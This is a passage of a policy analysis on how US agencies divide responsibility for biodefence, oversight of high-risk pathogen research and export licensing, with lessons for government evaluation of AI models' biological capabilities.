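In October 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials, proposed much stronger leadership. Its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* recommended putting the Vice President in charge, with a White House council to coordinate the departments and a single biodefence budget. The panel reasoned that one cabinet secretary cannot give orders to another, while a Vice President has the standing to settle their disputes and can speak directly to the president. It also found that White House offices generally took up a biodefence issue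 only when it affected a prominent matter they were already handling, as Currie told the Senate.

The panel later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. It is privately funded and has campaigned for its own recommendations since 2015, according to its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). GAO accepted that the members were well qualified but did not independently assess all of their conclusions. The plan also relied heavily on the attention of the Vice President, who has many other duties and whose successor may have no interest in biology.

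Congress chose a milder remedy, telling four departments in December 2016 to write a biodefence strategy together. The White House published it in September 2018. President Trump made the Secretary of Health and Human Services chair of a new steering committee, whose other members were the heads of seven departments and agencies. A team of staff from across government would list all of each agency's biodefence spending, look for gaps and help set shared budget priorities.

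The Health Secretary could not overrule the committee's other members. The committee sought consensus and referred disagreements to the National Security Council's usual process, while the president's national security adviser still led on policy. An agency that stood to lose money from a decision could therefore delay it until the White House intervened.

GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) draws on interviews with officials from all eight agencies about the strategy's first year. All eight agencies considered the process for finding gaps at least somewhat well designed, and officials from three said the government had never listed its work on natural, accidental and deliberate threats in one place before. The strategy also gave the agencies a common vocabulary, which matters when one agency thinks of anthrax as a cattle disease and another thinks of it as a weapon.

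Few officials knew how the list would lead to decisions. Officials from only one of the eight agencies thought the new bodies were well placed to assign responsibility for the gaps they found. Officials from four agencies were reluctant to redirect money from their core missions, and officials from four said the committee had no authority over agencies' spending. When auditors asked the health department how joint decisions would work, it cited two presidential memoranda, neither of which set out the steps.

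Much of the trouble came from shortages of money and staff and from delays at the White House. The health department had asked for $5 million to run the process, and Congress did not provide it. Some agencies could not spare anyone full-time for the coordination team, and one treated its share of the data collection as an extra duty. White House staff should have approved the strategy's milestones and the agencies' roles within 120 days of its release, but had not done so by January 2020, about a year after the deadline. Officials from two agencies blamed turnover at the National Security Council for a loss of momentum.

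GAO recommended clearer methods, a staffing plan and written rules for making and enforcing decisions. The health department agreed with all of its recommendations. The report came out on 19 February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

### Coordination moves to the White House

President Trump created a coronavirus task force in late January 2020 under the Health Secretary, Alex Azar, and on 26 February he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of it. This was not a fair test of the panel's proposal for vice-presidential leadership, because the panel had called for years of planning and a unified budget before any crisis. Pence took over during an outbreak, when the country was already short of tests and protective equipment.

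President Biden's strategy of October 2022 moved permanent coordination from the health department to the White House, under the national security adviser. It kept a broad definition of biodefence and added ambitious targets, including vaccines within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Each department still led in its own field. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026), an essay by a physician who writes on health and security, describes the health department as leading on pandemics, the Defense Department on biological weapons and the Agriculture Department on crops and livestock.

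Congress then tried to make White House leadership more durable. In December 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened the following year under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general. Lawmakers had reason to put the office into law, because in 2018 the Trump administration had folded the National Security Council's global health security directorate into another one, and the Biden administration had to rebuild it.

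A president can leave an office unused even when it was created by law. In 2025, news organisations reported that the pandemic office had been left with almost no staff, and Gerald Parker, who led the White House's biosecurity work, resigned that July. In February 2026, Nabi still found that no single body joined the departments' work into a coherent strategy.

The departments still had their own laboratories and disease specialists after the office lost its staff. That is an advantage of spreading responsibility, because departments can keep working when the central office stops. But nobody had the job of noticing gaps between the departments' work. A small White House office is also unusually easy to neglect, since it has few employees, runs no programmes of its own and has no outside group that depends on it.

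### Two failures with a single body in charge

The best-known failure of early 2020 arose within one agency, not from dividing responsibility among many. The CDC developed the country's first COVID-19 test, which the FDA authorised for emergency use on 4 February. The CDC sent kits to public health laboratories, which checked them before testing patients. Within days, many laboratories reported that the kits reacted to control samples containing no virus. CDC scientists later traced the problem to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another, and the health department's inspector general blamed weak internal controls at the CDC.

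The laboratories could not switch to tests they had developed themselves, because the emergency rules required FDA authorisation and for most of February only the CDC's test had it. On 26 February the agencies let laboratories leave out the most troublesome component of the CDC's test. Three days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests while they applied for authorisation. By then the country had lost about three weeks, and the virus had been spreading with very little testing.

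Although the CDC was a technical agency with a strong reputation and decades of experience in designing tests, expertise alone did not prevent its mistake. The fault spread nationally because everyone relied on the same test. Independent checks by dozens of laboratories caught it almost immediately, but the laboratories were not allowed to use any other test.

Allowing more suppliers also caused problems. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without first obtaining authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and the agency tightened the rules in May. Having many suppliers helped only when somebody checked their products against a common standard.

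The UK's experience raises a different objection to single leadership. Each major risk there has a "lead government department", which for pandemics was the health department. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that this model was unsuited to an emergency as large as Covid-19. A pandemic closes schools, borders and businesses as well as filling hospitals. The health department could plan for hospitals, but it could neither make other departments prepare nor properly check whether they had.

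The Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, those that affect most of government at once. It wanted the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the departments, to lead preparation for them. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments, help them fix problems and take unresolved ones to a committee of ministers. In its reply of January 2025, the government accepted a stronger role for the Cabinet Office but kept lead departments for individual risks, where they have expertise and working relationships.

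The Inquiry therefore wanted someone in charge, but above the departments rather than inside one of them, much as the American panel had in 2015. The British government's compromise resembles having a lead department for each domain, with a stronger body over them. It will be hardest to operate when a health emergency is growing into one for the whole government, because someone has to decide when that point has been reached, and the lead department may be slow to admit it.

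The Inquiry also found that planners had prepared for the wrong disease. The UK's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was built around influenza. It paid too little attention to stopping a new virus from spreading, and advisers did not challenge its assumptions enough. Several departments working from that strategy would all have missed the same things. The Inquiry recommended "red teams", groups from outside the system brought in to challenge its plans. This is a remedy for errors that departments share rather than for muddled leadership.

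### How much the reviews prove

GAO's reports are stronger evidence of confusion than of harm, because GAO mostly judged biodefence against its own lists of good management practice. Auditors can reliably show that written roles, agreed methods or a staffing plan are missing, but they can't show as reliably that people fell ill as a result. They still need to criticise plans before an epidemic happens, and a committee that does not know how it will make decisions is an obvious weakness.

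Crimson Contagion, a government exercise in 2019, came closer to testing the consequences. The health department and officials from across the country responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which federal agency was responsible for what, and the confusion affected what they did, at least in a simulation. The health department also found that it lacked both clear authority and the money to lead the response. Because these two problems appeared together, we cannot tell which mattered more.

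High preparedness scores are also a poor guide to results. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries on their plans and capacities, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had many deaths from COVID-19. The index measured far more than the division of responsibilities. Political choices, the health of the population and luck also affected the death toll, which makes it hard to attribute a country's success or failure to how its government divided responsibility.

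Structure was also rarely the only thing that changed. The 2018 committee had a new leader but no dedicated money and no power over budgets. Pence took over the task force in February 2020, and Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency funding within two weeks. No government has compared two arrangements with the same money, authority and staff. The biosurveillance centre perhaps comes closest to such a comparison. Its role stayed much the same while its budget and access to data grew, and its partners came to value it more.

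Some shared work went well. GAO found that the Defense Department's coordination with the health and Homeland Security departments was in line with good practice. The three share a research campus at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where they study biological threat agents under a joint governing structure and each can see what the others contribute. The biosurveillance centre, by contrast, asked for data and staff but offered its largest partners little in return.

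GAO reported that the White House science office opposed having one body evaluate high-containment laboratories across government, which it considered unnecessarily broad and cumbersome.

The record supports fairly modest central leadership. Agencies can share facilities and information without a common boss if each of them gains from it. They do much worse when one has to give up money, staff or control for the benefit of the rest, and somebody needs the authority to decide in those cases. None of the American reviews shows that the agency with that authority should also do the scientific work, and the CDC's test kits are a good reason not to rely on one laboratory.

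### One strategy for outbreaks and attacks

Both American strategies cover natural, accidental and deliberate threats together. GAO praised this in 2020 because it let officials compare all three. Nabi argues that it now hides the deliberate threat. He accepts that a joint strategy made sense when weapons used pathogens much like those found in nature, but he thinks AI has changed this by helping people design biological agents that existing defences don't recognise.

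Nabi's best example is detection. The CDC looks for new variants by sequencing samples from patients. An attack might leave earlier traces, such as an unusual order for synthetic DNA or a suspicious purchase of laboratory equipment, but people who track outbreaks in hospitals have no reason to look for them. After an attack, officials also need to find out who did it so that they can punish the attackers and deter others. Nabi fears that the larger and more familiar problem of pandemics will take up the money and attention. He puts pandemic preparedness spending in 2024 at about $20 billion, while CAISI faced a proposed budget cut of 35% for 2026.

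The spending comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests. Vaccines, diagnostic tests and hospital beds are useful after an attack as well as in a natural outbreak, so part of the $20 billion protects against both. Separate strategies would also be hard to apply in the first days of an outbreak, when nobody knows how it began. When a Florida man fell ill with anthrax in October 2001, the Health Secretary initially suggested that the man might have caught it naturally, but he was an early victim of letters containing anthrax spores. If one agency had handled natural disease and another had handled attacks, they could have spent those days deciding which of them was responsible.

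A single strategy could answer much of the objection by giving deliberate threats their own budget and lead official. Nabi would rather divide the new work between existing agencies. He would have DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead the evaluation of powerful biological design tools before release, and would put a Homeland Security office in charge of enforcing checks on DNA orders. Elsewhere in the essay, he wants CAISI to evaluate large biological models before release. A powerful design tool could fall under both proposals, so his plan would need a rule for which agency's judgement counts.

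The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its list of technology priorities in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for standard benchmarks, repeatable uplift studies, and secure facilities where evaluators can test models before deployment. The Commission wants these in place before a crisis. It also describes an exchange in which the government gives developers information about biological threats and agencies get access to advanced models. In 2015 the Commission's predecessor wanted the Vice President to be in charge of biodefence, but the new brief does not name anyone to lead the testing.

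## Who judges dangerous biological research, and how well has that worked?

Since 2012 the US government has tried to decide, before an experiment begins, whether its result would be too dangerous to create. That makes oversight of biological research the closest precedent for testing an AI model before release. Four arrangements cover research, laboratories and the threats that arise from them, and they differ in who assesses a danger and who can act on it.

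| Arrangement | Who assesses | Who decides | What the decision controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced-pathogen review, from 2017 | A review group in the health department | The agency funding the research | Federal grants |
| Select Agent Program | Inspectors from the health and agriculture departments | The same two departments | Legal permission to hold listed pathogens |
| High-containment laboratories | Each agency, for its own projects | Each agency or private owner | Whether to build and run a laboratory |
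| Project BioShield | Homeland Security for the threat, the health department for the medical need | The health department, at first with the president's approval | Purchases of drugs and vaccines |

### Funding agencies judge the research they pay for

In 2011 two research teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After the teams had made these viruses, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the government, asked journals to leave out key details. In March 2012 the board supported publication of revised papers.

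The government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" the same month. The term means legitimate biological research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policy told funding agencies to look for such work among their own projects, and a 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a role. The two policies applied to 15 listed pathogens and toxins and to seven kinds of experiment, such as those that might make a vaccine useless. The researcher identified the work, the institution assessed the risk and planned how to reduce it, and the funding agency approved the plan.

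In autumn 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department introduced a further review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains how this review worked. A funding agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) picked out proposals that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. It sent them to a group of specialists from across the health department, who weighed the risks against the benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. The funding agency was free to reject the group's recommendation. Health officials told GAO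 that the National Security Council had already determined that only the funding agency could award the money or attach conditions to it.

By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three proposals, all on influenza and from the NIH institute for infectious diseases. For two of them, the institute added the conditions the group had asked for to the grants. The group would have allowed the third with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that involved no enhanced pathogen. In these few cases, the funding agency was at least as cautious as its reviewers, and the lack of a veto did no visible harm.

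The more serious weakness was in referral. Three proposals in almost five years could mean that scientists rarely wanted to do such work, or that agencies were failing to spot it. The review group couldn't find out, because it saw only what the agencies sent. Nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, although their own infectious-disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases.

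EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that studied bat coronaviruses, received a grant that NIH did not refer for review. NIH officials reasoned that the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they could infect humans, and that the planned experiments were unlikely to make them more dangerous to people. That reading fits the definition, but it means that the review could not cover viruses whose danger nobody had yet established, for which a second opinion might have been most useful.

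The health department also kept the review group's membership secret. This was reasonable, since staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research, but as a result GAO could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. In March 2025 GAO still listed the undefined standard and the secrecy as unresolved. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reported that a later audit found the department still did not routinely publish key details about risks and precautions.

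### The policy that replaced it

The advisory board had wanted a wider definition too. In a draft report in early 2023, it warned that reviewers could overlook some dangerous work if they focused on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the two kinds of review. The policy focused mainly on experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen they started from.

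That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, work that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the White House took more than 14 months.

The replacement came in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Research that only might do so needs a review, which goes through these steps:

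1. The scientist states in writing whether the proposal could meet the definition.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five suitable experts, helps to analyse the risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks these statements and looks for cases that the institution missed.
4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
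5. The funding agency decides.

Several of these changes answer GAO's complaints. The review body must name its members and report publicly each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless, to look for dangerous work that nobody referred. Under the policy, experts must expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That standard is still vague, but it makes clear that the outcome doesn't have to be certain.

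The words "independent" and "third-party" in the body's official title overstate its independence. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it cannot overrule the agency that wants to fund the work. The White House also has final clearance over the agencies' plans for carrying out the policy.

Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virology, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and noted that it puts responsibility on the lead scientist. Scientists know their own experiments best, but they could lose a grant or months of work by answering honestly. The audits should help, as should the penalty for false statements, which can include up to five years without federal money for biological research.

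Other scientists think the ban covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that stopping research in such broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) made a similar argument. The policy exempts the development of essential vaccines and treatments, but a scientist may not know at the start whether an experiment will lead to one.

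The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. Agencies were supposed to set up the review body by 18 October and send guidance to institutions by 17 November. They have until 16 January 2027 to finish their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review process exist.

### Inspectors who share a department with the laboratory

The funding reviews depend on federal money, but the Select Agent Program has legal authority over anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on its list, whoever funds the work. The Congressional Research Service noted in November 2026 that, beyond this programme, the United States had no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties.

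The CDC runs the programme jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. Laboratories must register, follow safety and security rules, and admit inspectors. In 2017 the list had 66 entries, and 276 laboratories worked with them.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) judged the programme against five requirements for effective oversight. An overseer should be separate from the bodies it oversees, have the access and knowledge to review them, employ enough experts, share key information with those affected, and have the authority to enforce its rules. The programme did not fully meet these requirements. It had never formally assessed which laboratory activities were most dangerous, so its inspectors could not be sure they were focusing on the greatest risks. It also had gaps in staffing and training, and no joint plan to fill them.

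Independence was the hardest problem, because the health and agriculture departments both own laboratories that the programme inspects. The programme had some safeguards against conflicts of interest but had not assessed whether they worked. An earlier GAO audit, which HSToday reported, found that the programme was inconsistent when laboratories failed to kill pathogens completely before using them as harmless samples. It referred incidents at various laboratories for investigation and possible enforcement, but did not refer two in 2014 at the health department itself. The programme had no written criteria for these decisions, so this may have been confusion rather than favouritism, but an inspector from outside the department would not have raised that suspicion.

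In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had been shipping anthrax samples without killing all the bacteria. Over 12 years, it had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories. Agency records showed no resulting infections.

Britain changed its system after a similar conflict of interest. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright and infected nearby farms. The ministry that licensed the site's work on animal diseases was also a major customer for its research. The government then moved inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent regulator that does not run the laboratories. GAO noted that the British and Canadian regulators cover all potentially hazardous pathogens, not just a list of the worst.

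A list gives laboratories certainty, but it is hard to adapt to a new disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC did not add the new coronavirus to its list, because hospitals would have had to report every positive sample and only registered laboratories could have developed treatments. The law let the CDC waive such rules for at most 60 days. As a result, the programme also did not cover research that might make the virus more dangerous.

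In April 2021 an official at one institution voluntarily told the programme about a plan that could do so. That November the CDC listed hybrids of the new virus and the original SARS virus. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University described making hybrids of two strains of the new virus, which the listing did not cover. The CDC sought more flexible powers in 2023.

Joint management seems to have caused less lasting trouble than the conflicts of interest. GAO had criticised duplicate inspections, and by 2017 the departments had dealt with the problems it identified. They could coordinate their visits without either giving up anything important, whereas making the inspectors independent would have meant moving them out of both departments.

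### Nobody responsible for the total

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. The top two levels, known as high containment, are for pathogens that can cause lethal infections, often through the air. After the anthrax letters of 2001, federal agencies paid for many more high-containment laboratories so that scientists could develop vaccines and treatments.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found in 2009 that this expansion had begun without a government-wide strategy and that no agency was responsible for counting the laboratories or judging their combined risk. GAO reached the same conclusion in 2013. In 2014 it was still reporting that growth had followed each agency's mission and budget, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

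An invented example shows why the total matters. Suppose each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others. An agency might reasonably accept that risk when deciding whether to build one more. With 100 such laboratories, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 500, it is about 63%. Every agency could judge its own laboratories correctly while the country took on a total risk that nobody had considered.

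The White House rejected GAO's call for a single body to evaluate the laboratories as a group, although it had proposed similar work in a 2015 memorandum. In September 2022, National Security Council staff told GAO they had no position on the idea.

Private laboratories are even harder to count. They do not have to register with the Select Agent Program unless they plan to use a listed pathogen, so the health department may not know they exist. When GAO asked how much enhanced-pathogen research is privately funded, White House officials could not answer.

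Of the four arrangements, this one most clearly shows how dividing responsibility among several bodies can leave a gap. It is also among the easiest to fix, because a body could count laboratories and publish the total without having power over any of them.

### One department names the threat and another buys the vaccine

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to give companies a reason to develop drugs and vaccines that only the government was likely to buy. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years and split the decision about what to buy between two departments. The Department of Homeland Security first determines whether a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent poses a "material threat" to the population, serious enough to affect national security. The health department then works out the medical consequences, decides which treatments the country needs, and buys them.

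The division suits what each department knows, since Homeland Security can draw on intelligence about attackers and the health department understands vaccines. But the health department cannot use the fund against a threat until Homeland Security has acted, and Homeland Security does not have to pay for what follows. By early 2006, Homeland Security had issued determinations for only four threats, including anthrax and smallpox, and members of Congress were complaining about the pace. It issued many more that year.

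BioShield's best-known failure came after the hand-off from Homeland Security to the health department. In November 2004 the health department signed an $877.5 million contract with VaxGen, a small company, for 75 million doses of an anthrax vaccine still in early development. VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. Homeland Security had been right to regard anthrax as a threat, since anthrax attacks had killed five Americans in 2001, but the health department had misjudged the vaccine and the company.

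The hand-off therefore worked fairly well once it happened. It gave each department its own question to answer and required a formal answer to the first before anyone acted on the second. Under the enhanced-pathogen review, by contrast, the reviewers waited for cases from the agency whose judgement they were supposed to check.

### A single assessment with a basic flaw

Homeland Security also produced a wider Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which was supposed to guide spending on biodefence. The first edition, in 2006, compared 28 pathogens and toxins. Its analysts divided an attack into a long series of steps, such as choosing, obtaining, producing and releasing an agent. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each step, and a computer combined these estimates with models of how many people each attack would harm.

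This technique, called an event tree, comes from engineering, where it helps estimate the chance that a reactor or a spacecraft will fail. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found the department's version unsuitable. Terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, choose their weapons and can change their plans when they see how a country has defended itself.

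A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose terrorists could use either of two diseases. An attack with disease A would kill 1,000 people and one with disease B would kill 800, and experts put the probability that the terrorists choose A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. Expected deaths from an attack are 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 800 = 940. The government then stockpiles a drug that would cut the deaths from A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 800 = 310, so the drug seems to save 630 lives. If the terrorists learn about the drug and switch to B, 800 people die and the drug saves only 140 lives.

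The committee also considered the model needlessly complicated, given how little anyone knew about many of the probabilities, and too poorly documented for outsiders to reproduce. It advised the department to correct the faults before basing any decisions on the assessment, and to appoint an independent panel of senior experts to oversee the work.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the technique in 2010, arguing that event trees could still be useful for assessing terrorism risk, alongside methods that model an attacker's choices. That is reasonable if the experts who supply the probabilities consider how attackers would respond, and if someone revises the estimates whenever the defences change. Their argument does not resolve the complaint about documentation.

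Many specialists from different fields had contributed to the assessment, but they put their knowledge into one model, so a flaw in its structure affected all the results. An outside committee noticed the flaw because it could question the method as well as the numbers. The department deserves some credit for requesting the review.

### Proposals for one independent body

Critics of these arrangements have proposed several versions of a single overseer. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024, would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Most of its members would be scientists from outside government, serving alongside specialists in security and biosafety. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval. In the same year, David Gillum, a university biosafety officer, and colleagues proposed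 a broader national agency for biosafety and biosecurity, which would take on work now spread across several departments.

The best argument for such a body is that funders and owners should not judge their own projects. The Select Agent Program's failure to refer the health department's incidents supports this, as does Pirbright. A single body could also apply one definition to every agency's research and, with a new law, to private laboratories.

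However, the breadth of a board's definitions would matter much more if it had a veto. Microbiologists who fear losing useful research under the 2026 policy would have even more reason to fear a board whose only job was to find dangers. A new agency would also draw on a small pool of specialists, many of whom depend on the funding agencies for grants. If it adopted a poor method, as Homeland Security did in 2006, every decision in the country could suffer.

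The 2026 policy has one review body for the whole government, but that body has no veto. Judging by the 2017 system, this may be enough for cases that reach the reviewers, and the power to audit other proposals matters more than a veto. Neither power does much about private research. Institutions that take federal money for biology have to report dangerous work that they fund privately, but the policy can only encourage other institutions to follow its procedures. The White House acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such work would need legislation.

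### From experiments to AI models

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, drew on this history to suggest what AI evaluators should look for. They started with the seven kinds of dangerous experiment in the 2012 policy and worked out how an AI model might make each one easier. For example, because the policy covers experiments that change which species a pathogen infects, they proposed testing whether a model could help design such a change.

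They recommended testing for these abilities instead of asking about particular pathogens. A list of pathogens is easy to follow but can create false confidence, because an engineered organism may combine parts from several sources. The CDC's trouble with coronavirus hybrids supports their recommendation. They also thought evaluators could not test for every conceivable misuse and should start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic or a comparable disaster among animals or plants.

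They also recommended deciding in advance what score would be unacceptable and what would happen after such a result. Of the 12 AI developers they examined in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published specific thresholds for biological risk. The enhanced-pathogen review illustrates the danger of leaving thresholds unspecified, because officials worked for years with a standard that each agency could read differently.

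Pannu and colleagues took no position on whether one agency or several should run the tests. But they warned against simply copying laboratory rules, partly because users can combine AI tools in ways that older categories do not anticipate. They gave the example of a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the published model further on such data. A developer cannot recall copies of a published model, whereas an agency can withdraw a grant partway through a project and a laboratory can lock away its samples.

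AI evaluators have an easier job in one respect, because they can test a finished model and measure what it does, while research reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce. But researchers state their purpose and methods in a proposal. A general-purpose model comes with no such statement, so evaluators have to guess which of its many possible uses to examine. They also have to work much faster than the research review group, which received three proposals in almost five years.

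The government has less leverage over AI developers, too. Most of its power over research comes from grants, which the largest AI companies do not need. The two biosecurity policies of 2026 leave this gap open. Under both, the first federal check on a dangerous design usually comes when somebody tries to make it. The July policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, although the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field. The second, issued on 5 November, requires scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check their customers and the sequences they order. The Congressional Research Service points out that the duties under this policy fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

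## How do export control, investment screening and cyber policy share decisions between agencies?

The experts who review risky biology research can only advise the agency that pays for it. In export control and investment screening, several departments must settle on a binding answer for a waiting company. In cyber policy, many of the same departments decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw, and who does what after an attack. All these arrangements have written rules about who takes part and who leads.

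### An export licence in 90 days

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell many dual-use goods abroad. Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), gives the State, Defense and Energy departments the right to review any application. It requires officials to settle every application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

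Suppose a company wants to sell a large fermenter, which could also grow anthrax, to a vaccine maker abroad. BIS has nine days to check the application and send it to State, Energy and Defense, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. State recommends approval. Energy does not reply, which the rules treat as having no objection. Defense suspects that the vaccine maker works for its country's army and recommends denial, for which it must give reasons and cite the relevant law.

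When the departments disagree about an export license, the case goes to an Operating Committee with members from all four. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair, who considers the departments' recommendations but decides alone. If Defense loses, it can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of department heads, and then to the president. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the current licensing rule, keeps the executive order's timetable.

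| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and sends it out | 9 | 9 |
| The other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The assistant secretaries vote | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The department heads vote | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

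The steps add up to 90 days, not counting time when officials are checking the buyer or the applicant is supplying missing information. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. Defense would therefore take a dispute over one fermenter to the final appeal only if it considered the case important.

Intelligence officials sit on these committees without a vote. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, NIST, CAISI's parent body, can attend on some issues but cannot vote or make formal recommendations. The firm also says that if the assistant secretaries tie, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. Because four departments vote, ties are possible, and this rule gives Commerce an advantage.

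### Complaints about the lead department

Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia told the House in March 2024 that Commerce might be abusing its position on the Operating Committee, where it supplies both the chair and a member. He cited a 60% increase in decisions without consensus between fiscal years 2017 and 2019 (*Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, Congressional Record, 2024). He then claimed that the chair had ignored the other departments 60% of the time, which does not follow from that increase. His better evidence was that in more than a tenth of cases the chair had apparently taken a position that only one other member supported, though this does not show which side was right.

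McCormick's bill would make the Operating Committee vote on licences for Russia and for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Under the existing U.S. Code, a vote is optional and allowed only on certain subjects, such as jet engines and emerging technology. Representative Susan Wild supported the bill for a different reason. She pointed out that any department can hold up a decision by appealing, and hoped that a vote, with the chair breaking ties, would reduce appeals. The House passed the bill, but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 44 to 0 for a new version.

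The reviewing departments also depend on Commerce for information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS kept relevant documents in several computer systems, some classified and some not, and that reviewers could not easily see all of them. Energy officials did not always know that BIS had produced a background report on a foreign buyer. Some reviewers had recommended denying a licence just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shared more information at that stage.

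Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed on those conditions. They discovered this when they looked up old licences as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licences, and said it considered those conditions redundant or irrelevant. Even if BIS was right, the department that issued the licence could change a joint decision without telling the others. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that it consult the other departments before making such changes.

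Speed has been a bigger complaint since 2025. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and denied 2% of applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cited industry data that applications for chip exports to allies took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The two averages cover different goods, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the change. By August 2026 some companies had waited more than a year for licences to sell to China, according to the head of a business group quoted in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026).

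Current and former staff told reporters that the delays came from the top of BIS, where Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler wanted to review nearly every licence himself. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied to Bloomberg News that this had caused a backlog, and attributed the lower number of licences processed to a 43-day government shutdown and a fall in applications. BIS was already stretched. GAO found that it processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the number of licensing positions barely changed.

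If the staff are right, the 90-day limit has a weakness. A reviewing department that misses its deadline loses its say, but Commerce faces no similar penalty when it is late. The 1995 order also gives companies no right to enforce the deadline in court.

Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also decide which foreign companies to put on the Entity List, which subjects buyers to special export restrictions. They add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The government would in effect rather restrict a harmless company for too long than release a dangerous one too early. AI evaluators could similarly set a stricter voting rule for letting a developer drop safeguards than for asking it to add them.

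### Two departments answer for each foreign investment

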